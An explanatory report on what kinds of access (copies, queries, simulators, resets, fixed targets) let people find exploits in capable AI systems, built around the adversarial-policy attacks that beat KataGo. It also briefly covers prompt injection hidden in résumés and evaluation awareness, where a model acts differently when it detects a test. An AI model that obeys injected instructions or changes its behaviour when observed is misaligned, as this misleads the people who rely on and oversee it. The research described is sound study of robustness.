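# Query access, simulators and repeated trials as preconditions for finding AI exploits

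## What access to an AI means when looking for its weaknesses

An AI system can be very strong at a task and still fail badly in some situations. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such failures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists among the field's early results messages that evaded spam filters in 2004 and, later, pictures that an image classifier misnames after a change too small for a person to notice. In 2022, researchers beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, by training an opponent against a copy of it, though many people had expected stronger systems not to have these weaknesses.

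So people have beaten a superhuman AI by finding a flaw in it. Could they do the same to a hostile one, such as an AI that breaks into computer networks or flies an enemy's aircraft? The hopeful argument runs like this:

1. Very capable AIs still have exploits: ways of acting that make them fail badly, and that work again and again.
2. People have found such exploits.
3. Defenders in a real conflict with an AI could find them too.
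4. So an AI's superior ability need not bring it victory.

In *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer And See What Happens*, the blogger kingcnut makes roughly this inference, moving from Go to hiring software and government decisions. The blogger also concedes that many published attacks rely on access to the target's internals, a point that deserves more weight than the post gives it.

There are good reasons to think that capable AIs have exploits. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It subjectively estimated a 35% chance that nobody ever solves the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues argue that any Go program must have weak spots, because perfect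 play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 positions. This doesn't show how to find the weak spots, and they add that doing so could be very hard, because a program that trains by playing itself tends to find and correct the easy ones.

The conclusion requires more than the existence of an exploit. A trick that wins 10% better terms from an AI in every trade is a real exploit, but it would hardly decide a war, and FAR.AI would tolerate it in a system it still counts as robust. The conclusion can also be reached without exploits. RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent* argues that scientific and engineering limits apply even to a superintelligence, and that defenders can build on them. Someone could accept that argument and still expect nothing from a search for flaws.

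This section examines whether defenders could find exploits as other people have. The researchers who beat KataGo picked their own target and worked on it undisturbed, and those conditions may matter a lot. FAR.AI suggests that perhaps humans have similar flaws, which nobody has found because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to look into. If so, KataGo was beatable partly because it was easy to experiment on.

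### The basic terms

Suppose a spam filter catches nearly all junk mail but lets through any message with a recipe pasted underneath. Adding the recipe is an *exploit*. The filter is the *target*, called the "victim" in the Go papers. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. The simplest filter has one weight for each word, so "prize" raises a message's score and "colander" lowers it. Anyone who has these weights can run the filter on their own computer.

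A *query* is one input given to the target, whose output the attacker sees. A spammer testing a spam filter, for example, mails a message to his own account and checks whether it reaches the inbox. A *trial* is a complete attempt, which for the spammer is a message that has to get past the filter, find a reader and bring in money. In Go, a query is one board position and a trial is a whole game. A *simulator* replaces the real setting with one where the attacker's moves have no real consequences, such as a private mail server with invented customers. A *reset* returns the target and its setting to an earlier state, for example by restoring yesterday's backup of a filter that learns from complaints. A *fixed target* does not change during the attack, like a filter that does not learn and that nobody updates in that time.

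A spammer who cannot access the filter may practice on another company's, which is called a *surrogate*. If the recipe then works on the real filter too, the exploit has *transferred*. A spammer who has no copy of the target, cannot query it and has made no earlier trials against it is making a *blind attack*. In a conflict with an AI, defenders who possess its weights have a *held copy*. An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing or acting, usually learned by training, that beats one particular AI without being good at the task in general. For example, a program that wrote only junk mail with recipes in it would be useless for ordinary correspondence but would beat this filter every time.

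### Black, gray and white boxes

Security researchers usually grade access by how much of the target's internals the attacker can see, but they define the grades differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to write inputs and read outputs, and gray-box access as starting with a partial view of the model's internals, such as the activity of single neurons. FAR.AI calls query access gray-box, so a person typing into a chatbot has black-box access by the first definition and gray-box access by the second. NIST uses gray-box for a wide middle range that includes an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

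This report defines the types of access much as Wang and colleagues do. Black-box access means seeing only the target's actions. Gray-box access means seeing its network's outputs on any chosen input, which in Go includes the probability it gives to each possible move. White-box access means seeing the weights and inner workings. The audit paper adds a useful fourth type, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Defenders might have some of this material for an AI they cannot run.

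What the weights buy is easiest to see with a picture classifier. Let f(x) be the score it gives to the correct label for a picture x. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of f, which lists how fast the score changes with each number in the picture, in about the time of a few ordinary runs, and then shift all the numbers a little in the harmful direction. An attacker who sees only the scores has to estimate the gradient. The plainest method alters one number at a time by a small step h, up and then down, and takes

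[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ means "change only the i-th number". That is two queries for each number. A color picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so a single estimate costs about 300,000 queries. Attackers have since found much thriftier methods, which *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, catalogs. Even so, an attacker who lacks the weights has to make up for them in queries, and that is no hardship if queries are free and unlimited. In a conflict they may be neither.

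### Eight kinds of access

The colors of the boxes leave open whether the attacker can try again, what a failure costs, or whether the target will be the same tomorrow. The survey goes some way toward pulling these apart, since it sorts attacks by whether the attacker can interact with the target at all, how much each answer reveals, and what data the attacker already has. For conflicts the list has to be longer. "Access" can mean any of these:

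1. A copy to run: the attackers have the target on machines of their own.
2. Queries on any input, including situations that would never come up by themselves.
3. A faithful simulator of the setting in which the real encounter will happen.
4. Resets.
5. Cheap trials, in money and time, and in the harm that a failed one does.
6. A fixed target.
7. A clear signal of success, so that the attackers can tell a better attempt from a worse one.
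8. Secrecy from the target, and from whoever operates it, while the search goes on.

The eight kinds of access are separate, and in most situations people have only some of them. They are easy to mistake for a single thing because the people who beat KataGo had all eight.

*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) observes that when a company ships a model on its customers' devices, a malicious customer has white-box access to it. The same should hold for soldiers who recover an enemy drone with an intact and readable model on board. They can run the model on a bench, feed it any camera image and restart it as often as they like, but they don't get the weather, the jamming, the other drones or the orders under which the drone was flying. Similarly, the behavior of AI agents that work on computers depends heavily on their *scaffold*, the software, tools, memory and instructions around the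 model, and people who have the weights may have none of that.

Attackers can have their own copy of a model and still be unable to inspect it. The survey's example is a model sealed inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. The machine's owner can query the model without limit but cannot see its weights.

Attackers can query a model that runs on somebody else's servers, but they don't have a copy of it. The operator may charge for each query or limit the number of queries, and according to the survey, attackers sometimes hold back to avoid raising suspicion. A suspicious operator can change the model, so the attackers may no longer be studying a fixed target. Even on a machine that the defenders control completely, a model may identify its situation as a test, correctly or not, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it then acts differently than it would outside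 the test, the defenders will have studied the wrong behavior.

Each game against a live opponent has a clear result, but the opponent remembers it and can't be reset for the next trial. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an explainer on the forum LessWrong, imagined a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that a challenger could query millions of times while training a program to beat him. Nobody has such a simulator of Carlsen, but anyone can download the Go program KataGo and query it in this way.

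kingcnut describes job applicants' résumés that contain instructions in white text on a white background, which a recruiter can't see but the AI screening them can read. Because many employers license their models from the same few companies, an applicant can probably practice on the model that will read the résumé, or on a close surrogate. But the applicant doesn't know what instructions the employer has given the model, gets only one trial per vacancy, and at best receives a form letter, which could have been sent for any number of reasons.

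Games give an attacker unusually good signals about how an attempt went, and most other targets give less. The survey distinguishes targets that return only a verdict, those that add a degree of confidence for the few likeliest answers, and those that return it for every possible answer. Confidence figures let an attacker notice that a failed attempt came close. A bare verdict often doesn't show this, so the usual method is to start from an example that already gets the desired verdict and work backward from it. Some attackers get no signal at all. The survey's example is a malware writer who cannot query the victim's detector and has to get the program right beforehand by testing it on surrogates. Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and attacks do better when the training data of the two overlap at least in part. Another recent survey, *SoK: Colluding Adversaries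 in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), distinguishes adaptive attackers, who change the next query in light of the last answer, from non-adaptive ones, who cannot. By this definition, an attacker who gets no signal is non-adaptive, however many attempts he makes.

The eight are not independent. Software is easy to duplicate and restore, so someone who holds a copy can usually query and reset it, work on a version that stays unchanged while the defenders modify the original, and avoid detection by the original system. A copy does not supply a faithful simulator of the setting, or a clear signal of success where no rules define winning. This is easy to miss in Go, where the rules fully describe the setting and the score is the signal. Outside games, I expect faithful simulators and clear signals to be the scarce ones.

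 Outside games, people have to build both for themselves, and they may build them wrong.

### Finding an exploit and using one

All eight kinds of access help in finding an exploit, but using one requires much less. *David beats Go-liath*, by Gary Marcus, reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo, learned the trick from the trained opponent's games and then beat a top Go program 14 games to 1. He had no computer help during play. Wang and colleagues stress that a person in his position needs neither the weights nor the network's outputs, nor even many games to learn from. Defenders could in principle also search in a laboratory, where they have every advantage, and pass the result to people who lack those advantages.

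This works only for exploits that a person can remember or that a machine in the field can carry out. The LessWrong readers argued over whether a player who uses a flaw found by a computer has really won. Nobody cares about the credit in a conflict, but the explainer's author made a point in that argument that still applies. No one can memorize an enormous tree of winning moves, so the computer has to give the player a compressed idea that can be applied in positions neither of them has seen.

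Querying an AI on any input can also reveal a real error in a situation that an opponent playing by the rules can't reliably bring about. In 2022 Lan and colleagues got KataGo, running with little search, to play poorly by adding two stones to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the altered game record implies that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly bad move, and that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

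An exploit may also work only once if the AI learns from it or its operators read the logs. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly supposed that Carlsen, if he had an answer ready to a prepared line, might not want to "burn" it on a minor opponent. Defenders can fail millions of times while searching for an exploit but may get only one chance to use it. For each of the following cases, the comparison therefore covers which of the eight kinds of access people had during the search, what they found with it, and whether it worked on the real target under the conditions there.

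## KataGo, beaten by training against a copy of it

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Go players play against it and use it to analyze their games, and volunteers contribute computing power to train it further. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead, trying promising moves, the likely replies and the replies to those. Go programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

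Wang and colleagues estimate that the mid-2022 KataGo network plays like a weak professional without look-ahead, and better than any human with about 128 or more search visits per move. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. They chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Building the attack

The researchers wanted to train an adversarial policy against KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but the researchers limited themselves to gray-box access, so they could not start from KataGo and adjust it. They started their adversary from a network with random weights.

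The adversary learned by playing complete games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Self-play normally trains a program on both sides' turns, but the adversary trained only on its own, because training on KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. This step relied on most of the kinds of access covered in this report. The researchers ran KataGo on their own machines, so each game used only computing time, win or lose. Every game began from an empty board, and KataGo retained nothing from earlier games. The rules of Go provided both the simulator and the signal of success. The adversary could learn even from defeats, because its training method, borrowed from KataGo's, also had it predict details such as which player would end up owning each point on the board.

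To choose a move, the adversary looked ahead, and for this it had to question KataGo. On its own turns, its search explored the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the lines explored after c so far, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. N is the number of positions already searched from the current one, n(c) is the number searched after c, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that the search has explored little. KataGo's own search uses nearly the same formula, and on the opponent's turns it uses the mirror image, which favors replies that are bad for KataGo. On its opponent's turns, the adversary's search instead gave the position to KataGo's network and drew the reply from the probabilities it returned.

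This small change alters which moves look attractive. An ordinary search discards traps that a competent opponent would see, because it assumes the opponent will see them, whereas a search that queries KataGo can check whether KataGo detects them. This requires queries on arbitrary inputs, since nearly all the positions in such a search never arise in the game. It also requires a great many queries. The adversary used 600 visits per move. If it made about a hundred moves per game and queried KataGo on a few hundred positions before each, a million games would require more than ten billion queries, not counting KataGo's look-ahead for its own moves.

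Those queries went to KataGo's network without search, so the adversary was predicting the moves of a KataGo that does not look ahead. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's search for every predicted reply. This version models KataGo more accurately, but it multiplies the compute needed by the amount of search it simulates, and they used it mainly for comparison. The ordinary adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits a move, and in five of those losses it blundered from a winning position. When it simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in some of them, while one took 100,000.

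A random network loses almost every game against a professional-level opponent, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish every version from its training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on whenever it won more than a set share of its games. The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages, starting with a tiny early network, working up to the 2022 network without look-ahead, and then raising the visits in steps to 131,072 a move.

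The training record suggests that the adversary depended heavily on this ladder. After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it was consistently beating the 2022 network without look-ahead but winning almost no games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It struggled against opponents that look ahead until nearly 500 million steps. Researchers who could play only the full-strength program would have seen the adversary lose for most of the run, and slowly shrinking margins of defeat would have been their only hint of progress. Earlier versions of the target are thus a further kind of access, which the usual scale from black-box to white-box leaves out. People who capture or steal an AI will seldom get its earlier versions too. They could weaken the version they have by cutting its look-ahead, but KataGo would still play at a professional level.

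### Two exploits

Training the first adversary took 91,800 games and 20.4 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100). That is 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, which Wang and colleagues estimate at no less than 15,881 GPU-days. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed. The adversary then passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, the stray stones kept the areas around them from counting as KataGo's territory. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.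 Human players would agree to remove such stones before counting. The researchers had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play, and it lost under rules it had trained on, which counts against some observers' suspicion that it had merely followed human custom. The exploit depended on KataGo searching very little, and it stopped working at 32 visits a move.

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when passing could not change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the whole attack on this version, and the second adversary found the much deeper *cyclic* exploit. Besides training against their copy, the researchers could alter it, which let them block an easy exploit and push the training toward a harder one. With queries alone, they would have had to steer the search in some other way, for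 instance by not counting wins that came from an early pass.

An exploit that works on a modified copy may depend on a flaw that the modification introduced, so people have to test it on the real target. The patch made KataGo blunder in standoffs where passing is the best move, and one adversary in a separate training run learned to set up those standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

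The cyclic exploit passed that check. Against the unpatched KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits a move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. It had trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's own training compute, and had played 1.01 million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million in KataGo's training. Its share of the compute was much larger than its share of the games because games against KataGo take a lot of compute when KataGo searches deeply. Much of the training went into the last few percentage points of win rate, since an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

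### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of one color that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last of them removes the entire group from the board.

The cyclic adversary begins by building a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. With enemy stones on both sides, the ring begins to run out of liberties, but KataGo plays elsewhere. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses too many points to recover.

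In one game the researchers analyze, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary laid out the small inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of a game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

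Wu suspects that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network, unable to detect this, would count the same liberties several times. Wu reports a test of this idea in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In many misjudged positions, he broke the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, and the error went away. Wang and colleagues changed the color of a single stone in positions where this barely affected the real situation, and many versions of KataGo judged the two boards completely differently. Both tests suggest that the ring itself causes the error, though neither proves the double counting.

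More look-ahead helps KataGo only up to a point. The researchers took five positions that KataGo could still have won, from games it had lost at a million visits a move, and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five.

Wu had noticed before the attack that Go programs often misjudge such rings. Wang and colleagues had not known this, and nobody knew that an opponent could exploit it consistently, because rings are rare in normal play. A million training games produced a reliable way to get KataGo to build one. Access alone had not been enough. KataGo had been free to download for three years and professionals had studied it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw.

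### Beating programs without a copy of them

The cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to model its opponent, so it kept predicting moves that the other programs did not play.

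Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better with the method he had learned from the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including FineArt, whose code and weights are not public.

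In Pelrine's method, the player builds a small group, lets the opponent surround it, and then surrounds the resulting ring. The player must make the capture certain before the opponent reacts, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This does not require predicting exact replies, so the method still works when the opponent changes. The trained program depended much more on its model of KataGo, which it queried before every move in both training and the real match, so queries were part of using the exploit as well as finding it.

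Pelrine's wins without queries are the best evidence that access to KataGo mattered far more for finding the exploit than for using it. Concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues fits this pattern, because they too could train against their target's own network. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers's team attacked a copy of the Go program AlphaZero in much the same way, and won 90% of games when the copy played without look-ahead and 65% when it used 800 visits.

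The evidence is limited partly because the other programs resemble KataGo. Most or all of them learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and they shared KataGo's blind spot, so KataGo was an excellent surrogate for them. The evidence is also limited because the cyclic exploit happens to be easy to describe. Early in its training, the adversary was already beating weak versions of KataGo, but the expert who reviewed those games found no consistent strategy. If the search had ended there, people could not have learned the exploit, though a program could still have used it.

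### When KataGo changed

The target had stayed the same only because the adversary was trained against a downloaded copy. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the later work, the researchers disclosed the cyclic exploit to KataGo's developers in December 2022. Within days, Wu had spent several hours picking out and editing ring positions from the adversary's games, and from the middle of that month about 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from them. The adversary's results declined steadily over the next half year, and it won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits a move.

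Wang and colleagues downloaded the new versions and resumed training the adversary. After 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the old target fell from 97% to 56%.

A handful of examples was therefore enough to stop a known attack. The attackers were able to repair the attack because they could get the new version of KataGo, and without it they would have been left with an attack that no longer worked. KataGo's developers publish their updates, but an opponent in a conflict cannot be expected to do so.

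In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including some of the earlier researchers, tested whether a more determined defense would hold. They gave the attackers the same gray-box access and tested KataGo's continued training on ring positions, along with two defenses of their own.

In one defense, researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the hardened KataGo. Each hardened version learned to beat the earlier adversaries, usually with only a little look-ahead. The attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side, so stopping a known attack again took much less compute than finding a new one. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits a move. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at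 512 visits, after training with less than 5% as much compute as the target. It was weaker than the original attack at 4,096 visits, where it won only 4%. The hardening also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 visits on each side, the 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

Tseng and colleagues' other defense was to use a different type of network. KataGo and its relatives used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighboring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule about groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never encountered this program, won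 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

The table gives Tseng and colleagues' main results. They estimate KataGo's training compute to be higher than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack appears here at 10% of that compute instead of 14%. Each percentage includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

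| Target | Attack | Attack's compute, as a share of the target's | Target's visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
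| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | last adversary of the race | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after the arms race | newcomer | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's figure looks odd because the researchers trained that program only briefly, while the adversary's total includes all its earlier training against KataGo. The retraining alone took less compute than training the target had. The only new kind of exploit was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

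The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for almost a year and a half, and on positions from the two attacks against its predecessor. Even so, adapting the previous year's adversary to this network took only about 290 more GPU-days. The new rings were larger and more oblong. A person would see them all as the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against it practically every time. KataGo seems to have learned particular ring shapes one after another without learning the general idea.

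That was the most recent KataGo network in their tests. The program has changed a good deal since, and whether it still misjudges rings is an open question. In September 2026 the developers wrote on KataGo's training site that training was going well with new transformer models. The vision transformer's defeats suggest that the new design will not remove the flaw by itself, though that program was far smaller and less trained than KataGo is now. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo with a two-stone head start, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes calm territorial play in the deciding game and mentions no rings.

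Each of these defenses produced a new fixed target, which the attackers could then study at leisure. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a defense that updates the program during an attack. This would remove the fixed target, one of the conditions that every attack here relied on.

### Was it only expensive preparation?

A skeptic can accept all these results and still argue that the only weakness they reveal is KataGo's lack of resources for preparation. Chess and Go professionals have long used computers to prepare for opponents. Here a team used 2,223 GPU-days, about six years on a single GPU, to prepare for one opponent that was not allowed to prepare for them, so some success was to be expected.

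Wang and colleagues would not have counted simply training a stronger Go program as an attack, so they looked for a pattern in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the adversary, and they found it. A team member who is a novice at Go beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Six GPU-years of ordinary training should produce a better player than that. The adversary modeled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have hurt its play, although the researchers doubt that a better model would have changed much.

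Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness at level p as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it in at least a fraction 1 − p of games, without using more compute per move than the program does. At the 50% level, this cannot exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because a second KataGo would win half its games against the first. It is zero for an attacker who has the weights and may use them, since he can play a copy. The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games with about a seventh of KataGo's training compute, or a tenth by the later estimate.

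The researchers also wrote several simple programs by hand, inspired by their first adversary. These programs played along the edge of the board, in a spiral, at random, or by mirroring KataGo's moves. The best of them won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without look-ahead, but none worked well once KataGo had four visits a move. Every method that beat KataGo at full strength, including the one Pelrine used, came from the long training run. The adversary had to play hundreds of thousands of games before it could reliably beat a KataGo that looks ahead, and the researchers could run that many because each loss used only a little electricity.

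## How much a copy, a reset and another trial are worth

The researchers who beat KataGo played about a million games against it, while defenders in a live conflict may get only twenty trials. We can use simple probability to calculate how much that difference matters.

Suppose the defenders draw strategies at random from a large pool, and a share p of the pool triggers a flaw in the target. One trial fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

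1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 100,000, a million trials on a held copy have about a 99.995% chance of finding the flaw. Twenty trials against the real target have about a 0.02% chance, or 1 in 5,000. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

| Share of strategies that work | Chance of success in 20 live trials | Chance of success in a million trials on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | practically 100% |
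| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0002% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.1% |

A copy adds little if one strategy in ten works, because twenty live trials would probably find one anyway. It also adds little if only one in a billion works, because even a million trials on the copy would probably miss it. Between these extremes, a copy can raise the chance of finding a working strategy from near zero to near certainty.

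### When every trial fails

Defenders don't know p beforehand, but they can estimate an upper limit from failed trials. If n trials all fail, the largest p that is still plausible solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because any larger p would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p for small p, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

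Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove that a drug is harmless. A million failures on a copy lower the ceiling to 3 in a million. Twenty failed live trials are too few for the approximation, but the exact calculation gives a ceiling of 14%, so defenders can't rule out that one strategy in eight works.

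The ceiling applies only to the setting in which the trials were run. VentureBeat reported on tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, like the white text in the résumés. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed 200 times out of 200, so the rule puts its success rate there below 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Defenders who practice in a simulator that differs from the real setting could therefore discard an attack that would work there.

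Defenders can learn more from a failed query if they see the target's probabilities as well as its actions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of their queries was to draw a harmful answer from a language model, even when the model would nearly always refuse. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. From 900 queries, the researchers forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. If they had seen only whether each query succeeded, they could have concluded from 900 failures only that the chance of a harmful answer per query was probably below 1 in 300. The method requires either gray-box access or many repetitions of each query.

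### What resets add

Many exploits require several correct steps in a row. For example, a lock might have six stages with ten options at each. Only one sequence opens it, and nothing indicates progress until the end. Someone who has to start from the first stage every time may need a million (10^6) attempts.

Now suppose the same person can start at any stage, with all the earlier choices already correct. She starts at the sixth stage and finds the right option in at most ten attempts. She then starts at the fifth, following each option she tries with the correct one she found for the sixth. Working back to the first stage this way takes at most 60 attempts in total.

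A click after each correct choice would help just as much. She could start from the beginning each time, repeat the choices that produced a click and try a new option at the next stage, which also takes at most 60 attempts. A clear signal of progress can therefore partly replace resets. Resets would still save her from repeating the early stages, which matters if those take a week or sometimes go wrong by chance.

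Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, have studied these differences formally. They usually use a model called the Markov decision process. At each step, the learner sees a state and chooses an action, and these two alone determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. In a conflict, the target would be part of the environment that produces the next state. The model therefore assumes a fixed target, and anything the target remembers must count as part of the state.

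Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, compares three kinds of access to such an environment:

- With online access, the learner lives through one unbroken chain of events and can never go back.
- With a reset model, the learner can also jump to a state that chance picks from a fixed distribution.
- With a generative model, the learner can name any state and any action and receive a random sample of what would happen next.

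A generative model is a faithful simulator that can be queried on any input. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a way to choose actions using one. The method samples each action a few times in the current state, does the same in every state it reaches, and repeats this to a set depth. It then picks the action that looks best in this small tree of possible futures. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that this action is close to optimal and that the number of samples does not depend on the number of states, so the guarantee holds even for an environment with as many states as Go.

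But the number of samples grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With ten actions and only five samples of each, a tree six steps deep takes about 16 billion samples. The cyclic exploit against KataGo takes more than a hundred moves to carry out, so this kind of sampling could not have found it without a trained network to guide the search toward promising moves.

Kakade also analyzes a method that needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of states. For large environments, that is far fewer samples than there are probabilities in a complete description of the environment. Defenders with this kind of access could therefore learn to act well against a target without learning exactly how it works.

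Real simulators often allow less than a generative model does. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners who can return only to states they have already reached. Such a learner can replay one situation many times and so separate a good move from a lucky one. The three prove that the number of trials then stays manageable, growing only polynomially, under two assumptions:

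1. The learner starts with a set of candidate scoring functions, one of which gives the true value of every action.
2. Some fixed distribution over states would cover everything that any strategy often reaches.

Known methods without resets needed much stronger assumptions about the scoring functions. The algorithm behind this result takes too much computation to be practical, and a faster one requires further assumptions. The learned strategy doesn't need the simulator after training, so defenders could use it where they have no resets. As practical evidence, Mhammedi and colleagues cite Go-Explore, a program that returns to earlier states. It beat the best programs trained without resets by a wide margin at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration.

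In other settings, resets don't help enough. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) consider a learner who has a list of strategies to choose from but no scoring functions. They build a lock whose stages look different on every visit, so the learner can't recognize a stage or notice an earlier mistake. Even with a generative model, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of stages, because almost every state the learner could pick lies on a path that already contains a mistake. In a class of problems that includes this lock, the learner can succeed with a supply of well-spread starting states and the ability to return to any state already seen.

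The 60-attempt method has the same hidden requirement, that somebody can set the lock to its sixth stage with the first five choices correct before anyone knows those choices. Defenders can put a copy they hold into any situation they can describe, but they may not know which situations lead toward a failure.

### Failed trials that warn the target

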